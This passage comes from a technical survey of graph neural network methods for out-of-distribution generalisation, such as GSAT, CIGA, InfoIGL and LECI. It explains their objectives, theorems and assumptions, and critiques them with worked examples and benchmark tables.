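which measures how far p is from a fixed probability r. This r is not a budget, and its default is 0.7. With that value the penalty is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. An edge that doesn't help prediction therefore settles near 0.7 and stays in the graph 70% of the time. An edge that matters moves towards 1, because losing it in 30% of the passes would raise the classification loss.

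GSAT thus marks relevant edges by removing their noise and doesn't delete the other edges. Yan and colleagues criticise it because the weights of motif and background edges overlap. Some overlap is expected if background weights are near 0.7 and no weight can exceed 1. The noise is still essential. When Miao and colleagues replaced the random sampling with fixed weights, performance fell more than with any other change they tried.

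### What GSAT's guarantee covers

Miao and colleagues prove a theorem for graphs that each contain a subgraph G* with Y = f(G*) + ε, where f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of the whole graph G. It states that G* maximises the objective for every β from 0 to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as

(1 − β)·I(G; Y) − (1 − β)·I(G; Y | G_S) − β·I(G; G_S | Y).

The first term is the same for every subgraph. The second measures how much information about the label the rest of the graph adds to G_S, and the third measures how much information G_S contains beyond the label. Neither quantity can be negative, so a subgraph for which both are zero is optimal.

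With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once G* is given, so the second term is zero. With partially informative features (PIIF), the spurious subgraph carries information about ε, which breaks the assumption that ε is independent of G.

The wrong subgraph can then score higher on the objective. Suppose there are two equally common motifs and two equally common bases. The motif matches the label 75% of the time, and the base copies the label with 90% accuracy. The motif carries 0.19 bits of information about the label, and the base carries 0.53 bits. Each takes 1 bit to specify, so the objective is 0.19 − β for the motif and 0.53 − β for the base, and the base scores higher at every β.

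The proof doesn't account for label noise, which is a problem even in the fully informative case. The third term is zero only if the label determines G* exactly. With 25% label noise, the motif has a value of 0.19 − β, which is negative for any β above 0.19, while a subgraph that all the graphs share has a value of zero. The claim therefore holds for every β up to 1 only if the labels are clean.

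SPMotif has clean labels and fully informative motifs, so it should suit GSAT. Miao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues report these test accuracies in per cent:

| Network | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| GIN with GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| GIN with GSINA | 55.2 | 56.8 | 49.9 |
| PNA | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| PNA with GSAT | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 |
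| PNA with GSINA | 76.4 | 74.0 | 62.5 |

GSAT improves GIN by 6 to 13 points but does not clearly help PNA. Plain PNA beats GIN with either method, so on this dataset the choice of network matters more than the choice of extractor.

### Does the prediction depend on the selected subgraph?

An extractor can rank the edges correctly while the classifier still uses the rest of the graph. In the propanol example, the carbon–oxygen bond has the highest weight, but information about the chain's length still reaches the classifier through the soft mask. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) shows that recognising the invariant subgraph does not make a GNN invariant unless the subgraph is also faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the network reaches its prediction.

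Faithfulness tests usually check whether a subgraph is sufficient, meaning that changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction the same, and whether it is necessary, meaning that changes to the subgraph alter the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues found that a subgraph can do well on one published metric and badly on another. Scores also need a baseline, such as the score of random subgraphs. In an early test on molecules that may cross the blood–brain barrier, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reported an unfaithfulness of 0.22 for the subgraphs of one method, GISST, and 0.15 for random subgraphs of the same size.

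*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) identifies soft masks as one source of the problem. If edge weights are probabilities, the prediction should be an average over all the subgraphs that the extractor might sample. Most methods instead run the classifier once on the averaged graph. The two results differ when a linear GNN has more than one layer. Over two layers, a message can cross an edge and come back, which multiplies it by the edge's weight twice. If the weight is 0.5, the averaged graph returns 0.25 of the message. Half of the sampled graphs contain the edge and return the whole message, so their average is 0.5.

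To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues replaced the learned edge weights with random ones and recorded how much the predictions changed. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. An exact average over a graph with m edges would need 2^m runs of the classifier, so their method, GMT, trains with a limited number of samples. It then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier that needs no sampling. They report gains of up to 10% in both interpretability and generalisation.

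The training objective can also favour uninformative subgraphs. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a perfectly accurate model whose extractor makes all-or-nothing choices, the optimum of the GSAT, GMT and GISST objectives is the smallest subgraph that gives the same label. This suits labels that depend on the presence of a motif. But if a graph is positive whenever it has an edge, the optimum for a triangle is a single edge. That edge is sufficient for the label, but its necessity is zero because the label stays the same when it is deleted and the other two remain.

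In the worst case, the selected subgraph has nothing to do with how the network infers the label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these networks can reach the lowest possible error in this state, and that most faithfulness metrics can miss it. This can happen because the extractor processes the whole graph. It could infer the label from a spurious base and encode it by selecting one of two irrelevant edges, which the classifier learns to map back to the label. Azzolin and colleagues found that such selections can arise in ordinary training, and that an attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. They propose a metric that detects both cases.

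A simpler check is to run the extractor again on its own output. In the propanol example, the soft mask reduces the amount of oxygen that reaches the third carbon from 1 to 0.88. On a second pass, the weight of the middle bond falls from 0.50 to 0.44, while that of the carbon–oxygen bond falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. Tai and colleagues (2026) trace such changes to the altered messages around each edge. On data with known motifs, the unstable edges were mostly irrelevant, so they lower each edge's weight in proportion to its change between passes. This improved the explanations and required 4% to 6% more computation. It doesn't retrain the model, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut will continue to rely on it.

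Zhang and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help a network generalise. They train a new GNN with a penalty on its sensitivity to nodes that an explanation method marks as irrelevant. The method's score is the percentage change in accuracy on shifted data, relative to a GNN trained without the penalty. The score can be computed without knowing the true subgraph, but only on test data in which the shortcut has changed.

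### More than one invariant subgraph

All these methods extract one subgraph per graph, though it may be in several pieces. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single subgraph is too restrictive for molecules such as aspirin, whose activity it attributes to both a carboxyl and an ester group. The paper's method, SuGAr, trains several extractor–classifier pairs in parallel from the same starting weights. Each pair receives a copy of the graph with some edges randomly removed. The objective also penalises the dot product of every two extractors' edge weights, which is large when both select the same edges.

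SuGAr can combine the results by averaging the extractors' weights for each edge (or taking the largest), keeping the top k edges and taking a vote among the classifiers. It can also average the parameters of the trained networks into a single model, which adds no time at prediction. If a graph has only one invariant subgraph, the penalty for overlap pushes some extractors towards spurious ones. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend adding models one at a time and keeping only those that improve validation accuracy.

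On SPMotif at b = 0.9, Liu and colleagues report 84.8% for SuGAr, 61.3% for an ordinary ensemble and 53.2% for CIGA. Each of these graphs has only one motif, so the gain can't come from finding several invariant subgraphs. More varied extractors may instead raise the chance that one of them finds the motif. The size of the gain is uncertain, since Yan and colleagues report only 67.7% for SuGAr at the same b, below the 73.5% they report for GSINA.

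*PISA* (Ghasemi, Wani and colleagues, 2025) keeps SuGAr's parallel training but replaces its fixed rules for combining models. It freezes the trained pairs and feeds their predictions into a small neural network, which learns how much weight to give each pair for each graph. Average accuracy over six synthetic settings rose from 80.4% to 83.4%, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points within each setting. The small network trains with the ordinary classification loss, which can lead it to favour a pair that relies on a shortcut if that pair is the most accurate one in training.

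Invariant graph transformers apply the extractor–classifier idea to networks in which attention lets every node exchange information with every other node. Deleting an edge therefore no longer separates two parts of the graph. The mask has to act on the nodes or on the attention between them.

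## Matching subgraphs within a class: the CIGA method

An extractor can select any part of a graph, so the training objective must guide it to the invariant part. Causality Inspired Invariant Graph LeArning (CIGA) does this without environment labels by comparing graphs of the same class. Chen and colleagues derived it in 2022 from their causal model of graph generation, in which a hidden variable C produces the label Y and the invariant subgraph G_c, while the environment E influences only the spurious subgraph G_s.

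### The ideal objective

Let Ĝ_c = g(G) be the subgraph that the extractor g selects from the graph G. Ideally, training would solve this problem:

maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y) over the extractor and the classifier,
subject to: Ĝ_c is independent of E.

Maximising the mutual information I(Ĝ_c; Y) amounts to minimising the classification loss, which on its own lets spurious edges into the selected subgraph. If the invariant features are fully informative (FIIF), a piece of G_s may carry the same information about the label as a piece of G_c and can replace it without raising the loss. If they are only partially informative (PIIF), G_s adds information about the label, so including it lowers the loss. The independence condition rules out both mistakes because G_s changes with the environment.

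A program could impose the condition directly by comparing the extracted subgraphs across environments and penalising any difference, but it would need environment labels to identify which graphs to compare.

The condition also resembles matching feature distributions in domain adaptation. In the three-variable regression, that matching excluded the true cause because the cause's variance differed between environments. The condition is safe here only because the causal model assumes that E does not affect C. The NCI1 molecules don't fit that assumption if size is the environment, because their class balance changes with size. The features that determine the class are then more common in some environments than in others, so the condition would exclude them.

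### CIGAv1: agreement within a class

In SPMotif, the synthetic dataset of motifs and bases, a house on a tree and a house on a ladder have the same cause, the house, but differ in everything else. A good extractor should therefore return similar subgraphs for both. A house on a tree and a cycle on a tree have different causes, so if the extractor included any tree edges, the two subgraphs would look more alike than they should.

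Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule. The extracted subgraphs should share as much information as possible when the graphs have the same C, and as little as possible when C differs. Since C is hidden, they use the class label as a stand-in. They also drop the second half of the rule, because subgraphs that predict the label well can't be the same for all classes. The result is CIGAv1:

maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y),
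subject to: Ĝ_c maximises I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) among subgraphs of size at most s_c,

where G̃_c is the subgraph that the same extractor selects from another graph of the same class.

The method needs the size limit. A house has six edges, so with a limit of six, the extractor can keep a tree edge only by dropping a house edge, which lowers the agreement with other houses. Without a limit, the extractor can return the whole graph, and the method becomes ERM. The whole graph contains the house, so it has all the information about the label, and by Chen and colleagues' reasoning, the extra edges don't reduce the shared information.

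In practice, nobody knows the right limit, and a single limit may not exist, because the groups that make molecules insoluble vary so much in size.

### CIGAv2: a predictive remainder

CIGAv2 removes the limit by also using the part of the graph that the extractor leaves behind, Ĝ_s = G − Ĝ_c:

maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y) + I(Ĝ_s; Y),
subject to: Ĝ_c maximises I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y),
and I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y).

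It may seem odd to reward the remainder for predicting the label. The reason is that spurious edges are predictive too, and moving them into Ĝ_c takes that information away from the remainder. Take SPMotif with three equally common classes and a bias of b = 0.90, so that each motif appears with its designated base 90% of the time. The motif carries 1.58 bits of information about the label, and the base carries 1.02 bits:

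| Extracted subgraph | Remainder | I(Ĝ_c; Y) | I(Ĝ_s; Y) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | nothing | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Motif | base | 1.58 | 1.02 | 2.60 |
| Base | motif | 1.02 | 1.58 | 2.60 |

The sum rules out the whole graph but doesn't distinguish the motif from the base. The inequality does, because it requires the remainder to be no more predictive than the extracted subgraph. At b = 0.33 the base carries no information, so there is no penalty for including it and the first two rows tie.

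The sum can also favour splitting the motif between the two parts. If half a house is enough to recognise a house, each part would then get 1.58 bits, for a total of 3.17. Only the agreement condition prevents this split.

### The training loss

Mutual information between graphs is expensive to compute, so Chen and colleagues replace the agreement condition with a contrastive loss. Let h be the vector that a GNN computes for one extracted subgraph, h⁺ the vector for a subgraph from the same class, and h₁, …, h_M the vectors for subgraphs from other classes. The loss is

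L_con = −log[ e^φ(h, h⁺) / (e^φ(h, h⁺) + Σᵢ e^φ(h, hᵢ)) ],

where φ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The loss falls when h moves closer to h⁺ or further from the others.

This contrastive loss does more than approximate I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y). Taken literally, that quantity can't guide the extractor, because two graphs drawn independently from the same class provide no information about each other once the class is known, so it is always zero. The loss is useful because it also compares graphs from different classes, and so favours subgraphs that are alike within a class and different between classes. At b = 0.90, two graphs of the same class always share their motif but share their base only 81.5% of the time.

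The full loss of CIGAv2 is the average over the training graphs of

R_c + α·L_con + β·R_s·1[R_c ≤ R_s],

where R_c is the classification loss from the extracted subgraph and R_s the loss from the remainder, which has its own final layers. The last factor, which works like a hinge loss, is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training therefore improves the remainder's prediction only as long as it is no better than that of the extracted subgraph. CIGAv1 omits this third term. (The paper's combined formula lacks the minus sign in L_con, and one of its appendix formulas reverses the hinge condition.)

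### Two houses in one training step

Suppose a batch contains a house on a tree (graph 1), a house on a ladder (graph 2) and a cycle on a tree (graph 3). In the training data, 90% of houses stand on trees and 5% on ladders.

The extractor's GNN first computes a vector for every node. The weight of an edge is the sigmoid of the dot product of its two node vectors, so an edge between nodes with vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) gets a weight of 0.82. The extractor keeps a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest weights. For SPMotif the share is a quarter.

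Early in training, the kept edges will include parts of the base. To keep the arithmetic simple, let four numbers describe each extracted subgraph: the amounts of house, cycle, tree and ladder in it. If the motif and the base contribute equally, graph 1 has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), graph 2 has (1, 0, 0, 1) and graph 3 has (0, 1, 1, 0). Graph 1 is then as similar to the cycle as it is to the other house. Reducing the amount of base in all three subgraphs changes the contrastive loss for graph 1 as follows:

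| Amount of base | Similarity to the other house | Similarity to the cycle | L_con |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

The gradient therefore lowers the weights of the tree and ladder edges.

For the other two terms, suppose the classifier gives "house" a probability of 0.7 for both extracted house subgraphs, so R_c is 0.36 for each. The layers that process the remainder have learned how often houses stand on each base, so they give "house" a probability of 0.9 for the leftover tree and 0.05 for the leftover ladder. R_s is therefore 0.11 for graph 1 and 3.00 for graph 2. The hinge sets the third term to zero for graph 1, because the remainder predicts the label better than the extracted subgraph does, and keeps the term for graph 2.

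One gradient step on the combined loss then updates the extractor and the classifier together. The third term can do harm, because leaving some house edges in graph 2's remainder is an easy way to make it look like a house. Chen and colleagues note that a large β may remove part of the invariant subgraph, while a small β may leave spurious edges in the selection. A large α also interferes with the classification loss.

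In theory, CIGAv2 needs no size limit, but Chen and colleagues used the same share of edges for both versions and chose it on validation data for most datasets. This share ranged from 0.25 for SPMotif to 0.8 for drug molecules. Their experiments therefore test the effect of the third term, but not whether CIGAv2 can find the size of the invariant subgraph by itself.

### What the theorem assumes

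The main theorem of Chen and colleagues (Theorem 3.1) states that every solution of CIGAv1 or CIGAv2 gives a GNN that minimises the worst-case risk over all environments. It has these assumptions:

- the graphs in all environments follow the causal model, with either fully or partially informative invariant features;
- the step that turns C into G_c and the step that joins G_c and G_s are both invertible;
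- the training data contain equally many graphs from each environment;
- the invariant features cluster at least as tightly by class as the spurious ones, H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y), where S is the hidden variable behind G_s and H is the entropy that remains once the class is known;
- for CIGAv1 only, every invariant subgraph has the same size, s_c.

Invertible joining means that the finished graph determines which part is G_c. This can fail even for simple graphs. A ladder contains cycles, so when a motif is attached to a ladder, a cycle in the resulting graph is not necessarily the motif. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the GNN must also be powerful enough to distinguish G_c from G_c with spurious edges attached.

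Equal environment sizes matter because the method compares random pairs of graphs. If two laboratories supply equal numbers of graphs, half of all pairs contain graphs from different laboratories. If one laboratory supplies 95% of the graphs, only 9.5% of pairs contain graphs from different laboratories, and in most of the other pairs both graphs share that laboratory's habits.

CIGAv2's inequality is justified by the clustering assumption, but the proof mistakenly writes I(C; Y) as H(Y) − H(C | Y), where the first term should be H(C). The error is harmless if C fully determines the label, since nothing can then be more informative about the label than C. With noisy labels, the inequality can fail even when the assumption holds. In the GSAT example, the base predicted the noisy label better than the motif did. If the base also comes in two sizes at random, H(C | Y) is 0.81 bits and H(S |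 Y) is 1.47 bits, so the assumption holds. But the base still carries more information about the label than the motif, so the inequality rules out the correct selection.

The agreement condition has a more serious problem. The proof relies on the claim that swapping an invariant edge for a spurious one lowers I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y). This requires the invariant parts of two graphs to be informative about each other even when the class is known, and those of independently drawn graphs are not. The argument could work for pairs that share the same C in classes where C can take several values, but C is hidden. The theorem therefore supports CIGA less than it appears to. It also applies to exact solutions of the two problems, not to networks trained with the contrastive loss.

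Chen and colleagues nevertheless list CIGA as the only graph method with a guarantee for both fully and partially informative features. They say that GIB, an earlier extractor based on the information bottleneck, has a guarantee only for fully informative features, and that DIR has none.

### Results on SPMotif

Chen and colleagues trained each method five times on the structure version of SPMotif and on the mixed version, where the node features are spurious too. Besides ERM, the comparison includes two GNNs that select subgraphs, ASAP and DIR, and CNC, which uses a contrastive loss without an extractor. These are the test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations:

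| Method | Structure, b = 0.33 | Structure, b = 0.60 | Structure, b = 0.90 | Mixed, b = 0.33 | Mixed, b = 0.60 | Mixed, b = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5 ± 3.5 | 55.5 ± 4.8 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 58.2 ± 4.3 | 49.3 ± 8.2 | 41.4 ± 3.3 |
| ASAP | 64.9 ± 13.8 | 64.9 ± 10.6 | 57.3 ± 14.5 | 66.9 ± 15.0 | 59.8 ± 6.8 | 50.5 ± 4.9 |
| DIR | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 48.7 ± 14.8 | 41.9 ± 9.4 | 67.3 ± 4.1 | 51.7 ± 14.1 | 38.6 ± 5.9 |
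| CNC | 70.4 ± 2.6 | 66.8 ± 9.4 | 50.3 ± 10.7 | 65.8 ± 4.4 | 59.3 ± 5.3 | 41.6 ± 1.9 |
| CIGAv1 | 71.1 ± 3.6 | 63.2 ± 9.6 | 51.8 ± 7.3 | 74.4 ± 1.9 | 64.5 ± 8.2 | 49.0 ± 9.9 |
| CIGAv2 | 77.3 ± 9.1 | 69.3 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 7.4 | 72.4 ± 4.8 | 70.8 ± 7.5 | 54.3 ± 5.4 |

CIGAv2 beats ERM by 13 to 22 points in every column, more than the spread between runs can explain. Its lead over the best other baseline is less certain. In the structure version at b = 0.60, CIGAv2 is 2.5 points ahead of CNC, whose standard deviation is 9.4. CIGAv1 loses to ASAP in three of the six columns. Even when the base carries no information about the label, both versions of CIGA remain well below the 88.7% that ERM reaches on shuffled data.

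The comparison with CNC and DIR suggests that the extractor and the contrastive loss work better together than either does alone. DIR, which has an extractor but no contrastive loss, does worse than ERM in four columns.

Only the training graphs were biased. Chen and colleagues chose settings and decided when to stop training using validation graphs in which motifs and bases were paired at random, as in the test data. All the methods had this advantage, but a user with only biased data would not.

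### Results on molecules and other real data

Gains on real molecules are much smaller. DrugOOD is a benchmark for predicting whether a drug molecule binds to its target, and it separates training and test molecules by assay (the laboratory test that produced the label), scaffold or size. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, in per cent:

| Method | Assay | Scaffold | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
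| ERM | 71.8 ± 0.3 | 68.9 ± 0.6 | 66.7 ± 1.1 |
| IRM, random environments | 72.1 ± 0.5 | 68.7 ± 0.7 | 66.5 ± 0.4 |
| DIR | 68.3 ± 1.4 | 63.9 ± 1.4 | 60.4 ± 1.4 |
| CIGAv1 | 72.7 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.9 | 67.2 ± 0.9 |
| CIGAv2 | 73.2 ± 0.4 | 69.7 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 0.8 |
| ERM on shuffled data | 85.6 ± 1.4 | 84.7 ± 1.6 | 85.8 ± 1.3 |

CIGAv2 gains 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1 points over ERM, which closes only 5% to 10% of the gap between ERM on shifted data and ERM on shuffled data. CIGAv2 took 46 seconds for each pass through the scaffold data, compared with 8 for ERM. When Chen and colleagues trained on molecules from a single assay, so that there was no variation between assays to learn from, CIGAv2 scored 64.3 ± 0.9 and ERM scored 63.3 ± 2.7.

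To test generalisation to larger graphs, they trained on the smaller half of the graphs in each of four datasets, two of molecules (NCI1 and NCI109) and two of proteins (PROTEINS and DD), and tested on the largest tenth. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Γ-GIN is a GNN version of Bevilacqua and colleagues' pattern densities, and the WL kernel is an older method that compares graphs by counting local patterns.

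| Dataset | ERM | WL kernel | Γ-GIN | CIGAv1 | CIGAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |
| PROTEINS | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| DD | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.08 |

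CIGAv1 has the highest average, 0.29, against 0.27 for CIGAv2, 0.25 for Γ-GIN and 0.20 for ERM. Much of its lead comes from PROTEINS. On DD, all four neural methods are within 0.03 of one another, and on NCI1 the WL kernel is far ahead.

Chen and colleagues also converted Colored MNIST into graphs of image patches. In training, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit's shape matches it only 75% of the time, so the spurious feature clusters more tightly by class than the invariant one, contrary to the theorem's assumption. CIGAv2 reached 44.9 ± 4.3% accuracy, compared with 14.0 ± 5.5% for ERM and 19.8 ± 17.1% for CIGAv1. This was the best result of any method they tried, but still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The validation images had the same reversed colours as the test images, which helped in choosing the settings.

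### InfoIGL: soft weights and class centres

*Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents InfoIGL, which also matches graphs within a class but changes how the network selects and compares them. The journal version appeared in January 2026 (Frontiers Journals, 2026).

InfoIGL multiplies the vectors of nodes and edges by attention weights, so that unimportant parts count for less, and combines the results into one vector per graph. Because it does not cut out a subgraph, it needs no size limit and has no remainder. Mao and colleagues call the attention weights a redundancy filter and motivate them with the information bottleneck. But unlike GSAT's loss, InfoIGL's has no term that penalises information about the input. The filter is trained only with the classification loss and two contrastive losses.

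One of these compares individual graphs, as in CIGA. The other compares each graph with the centre of every class, which is a weighted average of that class's graph vectors. In the example with two houses, the centre of the house class is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Graph 1 has a similarity of 0.87 to this centre but only 0.5 to graph 2, because averaging dilutes the differences between bases. But averaging does not remove a base that most houses share, so if 90% of houses stand on trees, the centre contains nearly as much tree as house.

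Pulling all graphs of a class together can also make the network map every graph to the same point. To prevent this, InfoIGL moves each graph's vector part of the way towards its class centre before comparing individual graphs. It then pushes the graph away from the graphs of other classes that lie closest to that centre.

Mao and colleagues compared the full method with versions that had only the filter or only the contrastive losses, and also ran CIGA themselves. Most of the tests come from GOOD, and BBBP is a set of molecules that may cross the blood–brain barrier. Scores are accuracies for Motif and CMNIST and areas under the ROC curve for molecules, all in per cent:

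| Test | ERM | CIGA | Filter only | Contrast only | InfoIGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, size | 70.8 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 85.5 |
| Motif, base | 81.4 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| HIV, size | 63.3 | 66.0 | 77.0 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| HIV, scaffold | 72.3 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| BBBP, size | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 75.3 | 83.4 |
| BBBP, scaffold | 68.1 | 66.4 | 74.5 | 65.6 | 77.1 |
| CMNIST, colour | 28.6 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 38.9 |

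InfoIGL beats ERM by 5 to 30 points on six of seven tests but doesn't improve on it on the seventh, HIV scaffolds. Contrastive losses without the filter do worse than ERM on four of the seven, which again suggests that matching within a class needs some selection first. Mao and colleagues found the method sensitive to the weight of the loss that compares individual graphs, and they have not yet tested it on larger real-world datasets.

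CIGA scores below ERM on six of these tests. However, according to a January 2023 announcement in its GitHub repository, CIGA was the best method on all 14 GOOD datasets tried, including versions of Motif, HIV and CMNIST. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since CIGA's results depend on α, β and the share of edges it keeps.

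## Making up for missing environment labels

CIGA does without environment labels by comparing graphs of the same class. Other methods replace the missing labels more directly by building artificial environments, inferring environments from the training data, or learning the spurious features first and then removing them. One recent method looks instead for subgraphs that produce a strong response in the network. LECI uses recorded labels, which provide the information that these methods have to make up for.

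### LECI: when the labels exist

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that environment labels for graphs are often available, because a program can group molecules by scaffold or sentences by length. Their method, LECI, takes its extractor from GSAT and splits each graph into a selected subgraph Ĝ_c and a remainder Ĝ_s. Training imposes two conditions:

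- Ĝ_c is independent of the environment E;
- Ĝ_s is independent of the label Y.

The first condition keeps spurious edges out of the selection, since they vary with the environment. On its own, it would allow a selection that misses most of the invariant subgraph, or an empty one. The second condition prevents this, because an invariant edge in the remainder would help predict the label.

To impose the first condition, LECI trains a discriminator, a separate network that predicts E from Ĝ_c. If the discriminator is as good as possible, then

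I(E; Ĝ_c) = H(E) − (the discriminator's average loss).

With two equally common environments, H(E) is 1 bit. A discriminator that can only guess has a loss of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If the selection includes enough of the base to identify the environment 90% of the time, the loss is 0.47 bits and the selection carries 0.53 bits about E. A second discriminator predicts Y from Ĝ_s. With L_E and L_Y as the losses of the two discriminators, the extractor minimises

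R_c − λ_E·L_E − λ_Y·L_Y,

where R_c is the classification loss from Ĝ_c. The discriminators minimise L_E and L_Y, while the extractor receives their gradients with the sign reversed. The formula for mutual information holds only for a well-trained discriminator, so Gui and colleagues start with both weights at zero and raise them gradually. For datasets whose shift is in the node features, they first pass the features through a small network that removes information about the environment in the same way.

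The second condition is exact only if the spurious subgraph depends on the environment alone. With fully or partially informative invariant features (FIIF or PIIF), the spurious subgraph also predicts the label. Gui and colleagues therefore give the first condition priority and, among the selections that satisfy it, look for the one whose remainder is least informative about the label. All these remainders contain the whole spurious subgraph, and any invariant edges left in them can only add information about the label, so the correct split gives the minimum. CIGAv2, which has no environment labels, instead favours remainders that predict the label.

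LECI's theorem requires every part of the spurious subgraph to vary with the environment. Colour in the original Colored MNIST does not meet this requirement, because about half the images are red in every environment and only the agreement between colour and label changes. Selecting colour alone would therefore pass the first condition. The second condition would favour this choice, because it leaves shape in the remainder, which carries only 0.19 bits about the label, whereas selecting shape would leave colour, which carries 0.39. Like CIGA's ideal objective, LECI also assumes that the environment does not affect the invariant subgraph.

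On GOOD-Motif, LECI needed both conditions. These are the test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Training | New bases | Larger graphs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.9 ± 11.1 | 56.6 ± 7.1 |
| Extractor without either condition | 58.4 ± 9.5 | 65.2 ± 6.5 |
| Label condition only | 62.1 ± 9.4 | 53.6 ± 6.9 |
| Environment condition only | 64.0 ± 21.3 | 38.7 ± 1.9 |
| Both (LECI) | 84.6 ± 2.2 | 71.4 ± 2.0 |

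The label condition would be unnecessary if the classification loss brought missing invariant edges back into the selection, as it should in principle. Gui and colleagues suggest that it fails to do so because little of its gradient reaches the edges that the extractor has discarded.

They also built a version of the dataset in which either the motif or the label determines the size of the base 90% of the time. When the motif determined the size, LECI scored 77.7 ± 3.9% and ERM scored 37.2 ± 3.7%. When the label determined it, the partially informative case, LECI scored 69.4 ± 7.5%, hardly above IRM's 68.3 ± 10.4%.

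### Generating environments: DIR and GREA

Without environment labels, a method can create variation by attaching the estimated invariant part of one graph to the remainder of another. The new example keeps the class label of the graph that supplied the invariant part. DIR and GREA do this, and need only the graphs, their class labels and a preset size for the invariant part.

DIR, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest scores, and stores the remainders of all the training graphs in a memory bank. It then pairs the kept subgraphs with remainders drawn from the bank. All pairs with the same remainder s form one artificial environment with risk R^s, and the objective has the form of V-REx:

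minimise the mean of R^s over s + λ·Var(R^s).

DIR uses one classifier to score the classes from the kept subgraph and another to score them from the remainder. Instead of building the combined graphs, it multiplies each score from the first classifier by the sigmoid of the second's score for the same class.

Suppose the first classifier gives a house graph a score of 2 for "house" and 1 for "cycle". The second has learned that houses usually stand on trees, so it scores a tree 2 and −2 and a ladder −2 and 2. Paired with a tree, the house graph gets combined scores of 1.76 and 0.12 and a loss of 0.18. Paired with a ladder, it gets 0.24 and 0.88 and a loss of 1.06. The variance term penalises the gap between these losses. If the first classifier's scores were 2 and −2, the loss would be 0.13 with either the tree or the ladder, so training favours kept subgraphs that identify the class clearly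 on their own. At test time, DIR uses only the first classifier.

On SPMotif at b = 0.9, Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.9 ± 0.6% for DIR and 33.6 ± 1.0% for ERM. Without the variance term, DIR reached 37.1 ± 1.6%, so more than half of the gain came from the recombination. But on average only about one of DIR's five highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif, so the gain doesn't show that DIR found the invariant subgraph.

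GREA, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, designed for small datasets of molecules and polymers, recombines vectors instead of predictions. A first GNN gives each node v a weight m_v between 0 and 1. A second GNN computes the node vectors h_v, and GREA adds them up in two ways:

invariant part: Σ m_v·h_v,
remainder: Σ (1 − m_v)·h_v.

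The vector for a recombined graph is the invariant part of graph i plus the remainder of graph j, and it keeps the label of graph i. A batch of B graphs yields B − 1 new examples for each graph without further message passing. The loss has three terms: the classification loss from the invariant part alone, the average loss over the recombined examples, and a penalty when the average node weight differs from a preset value γ. Predictions for new graphs use only the invariant part.

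The second GNN runs on the whole graph before the split, so the vector of a motif node next to the base already contains information about the base, and a weight of 1 keeps it. Liu and colleagues regard this context as an advantage for predicting chemical properties, but it is a leak when the model has to generalise to new bases.

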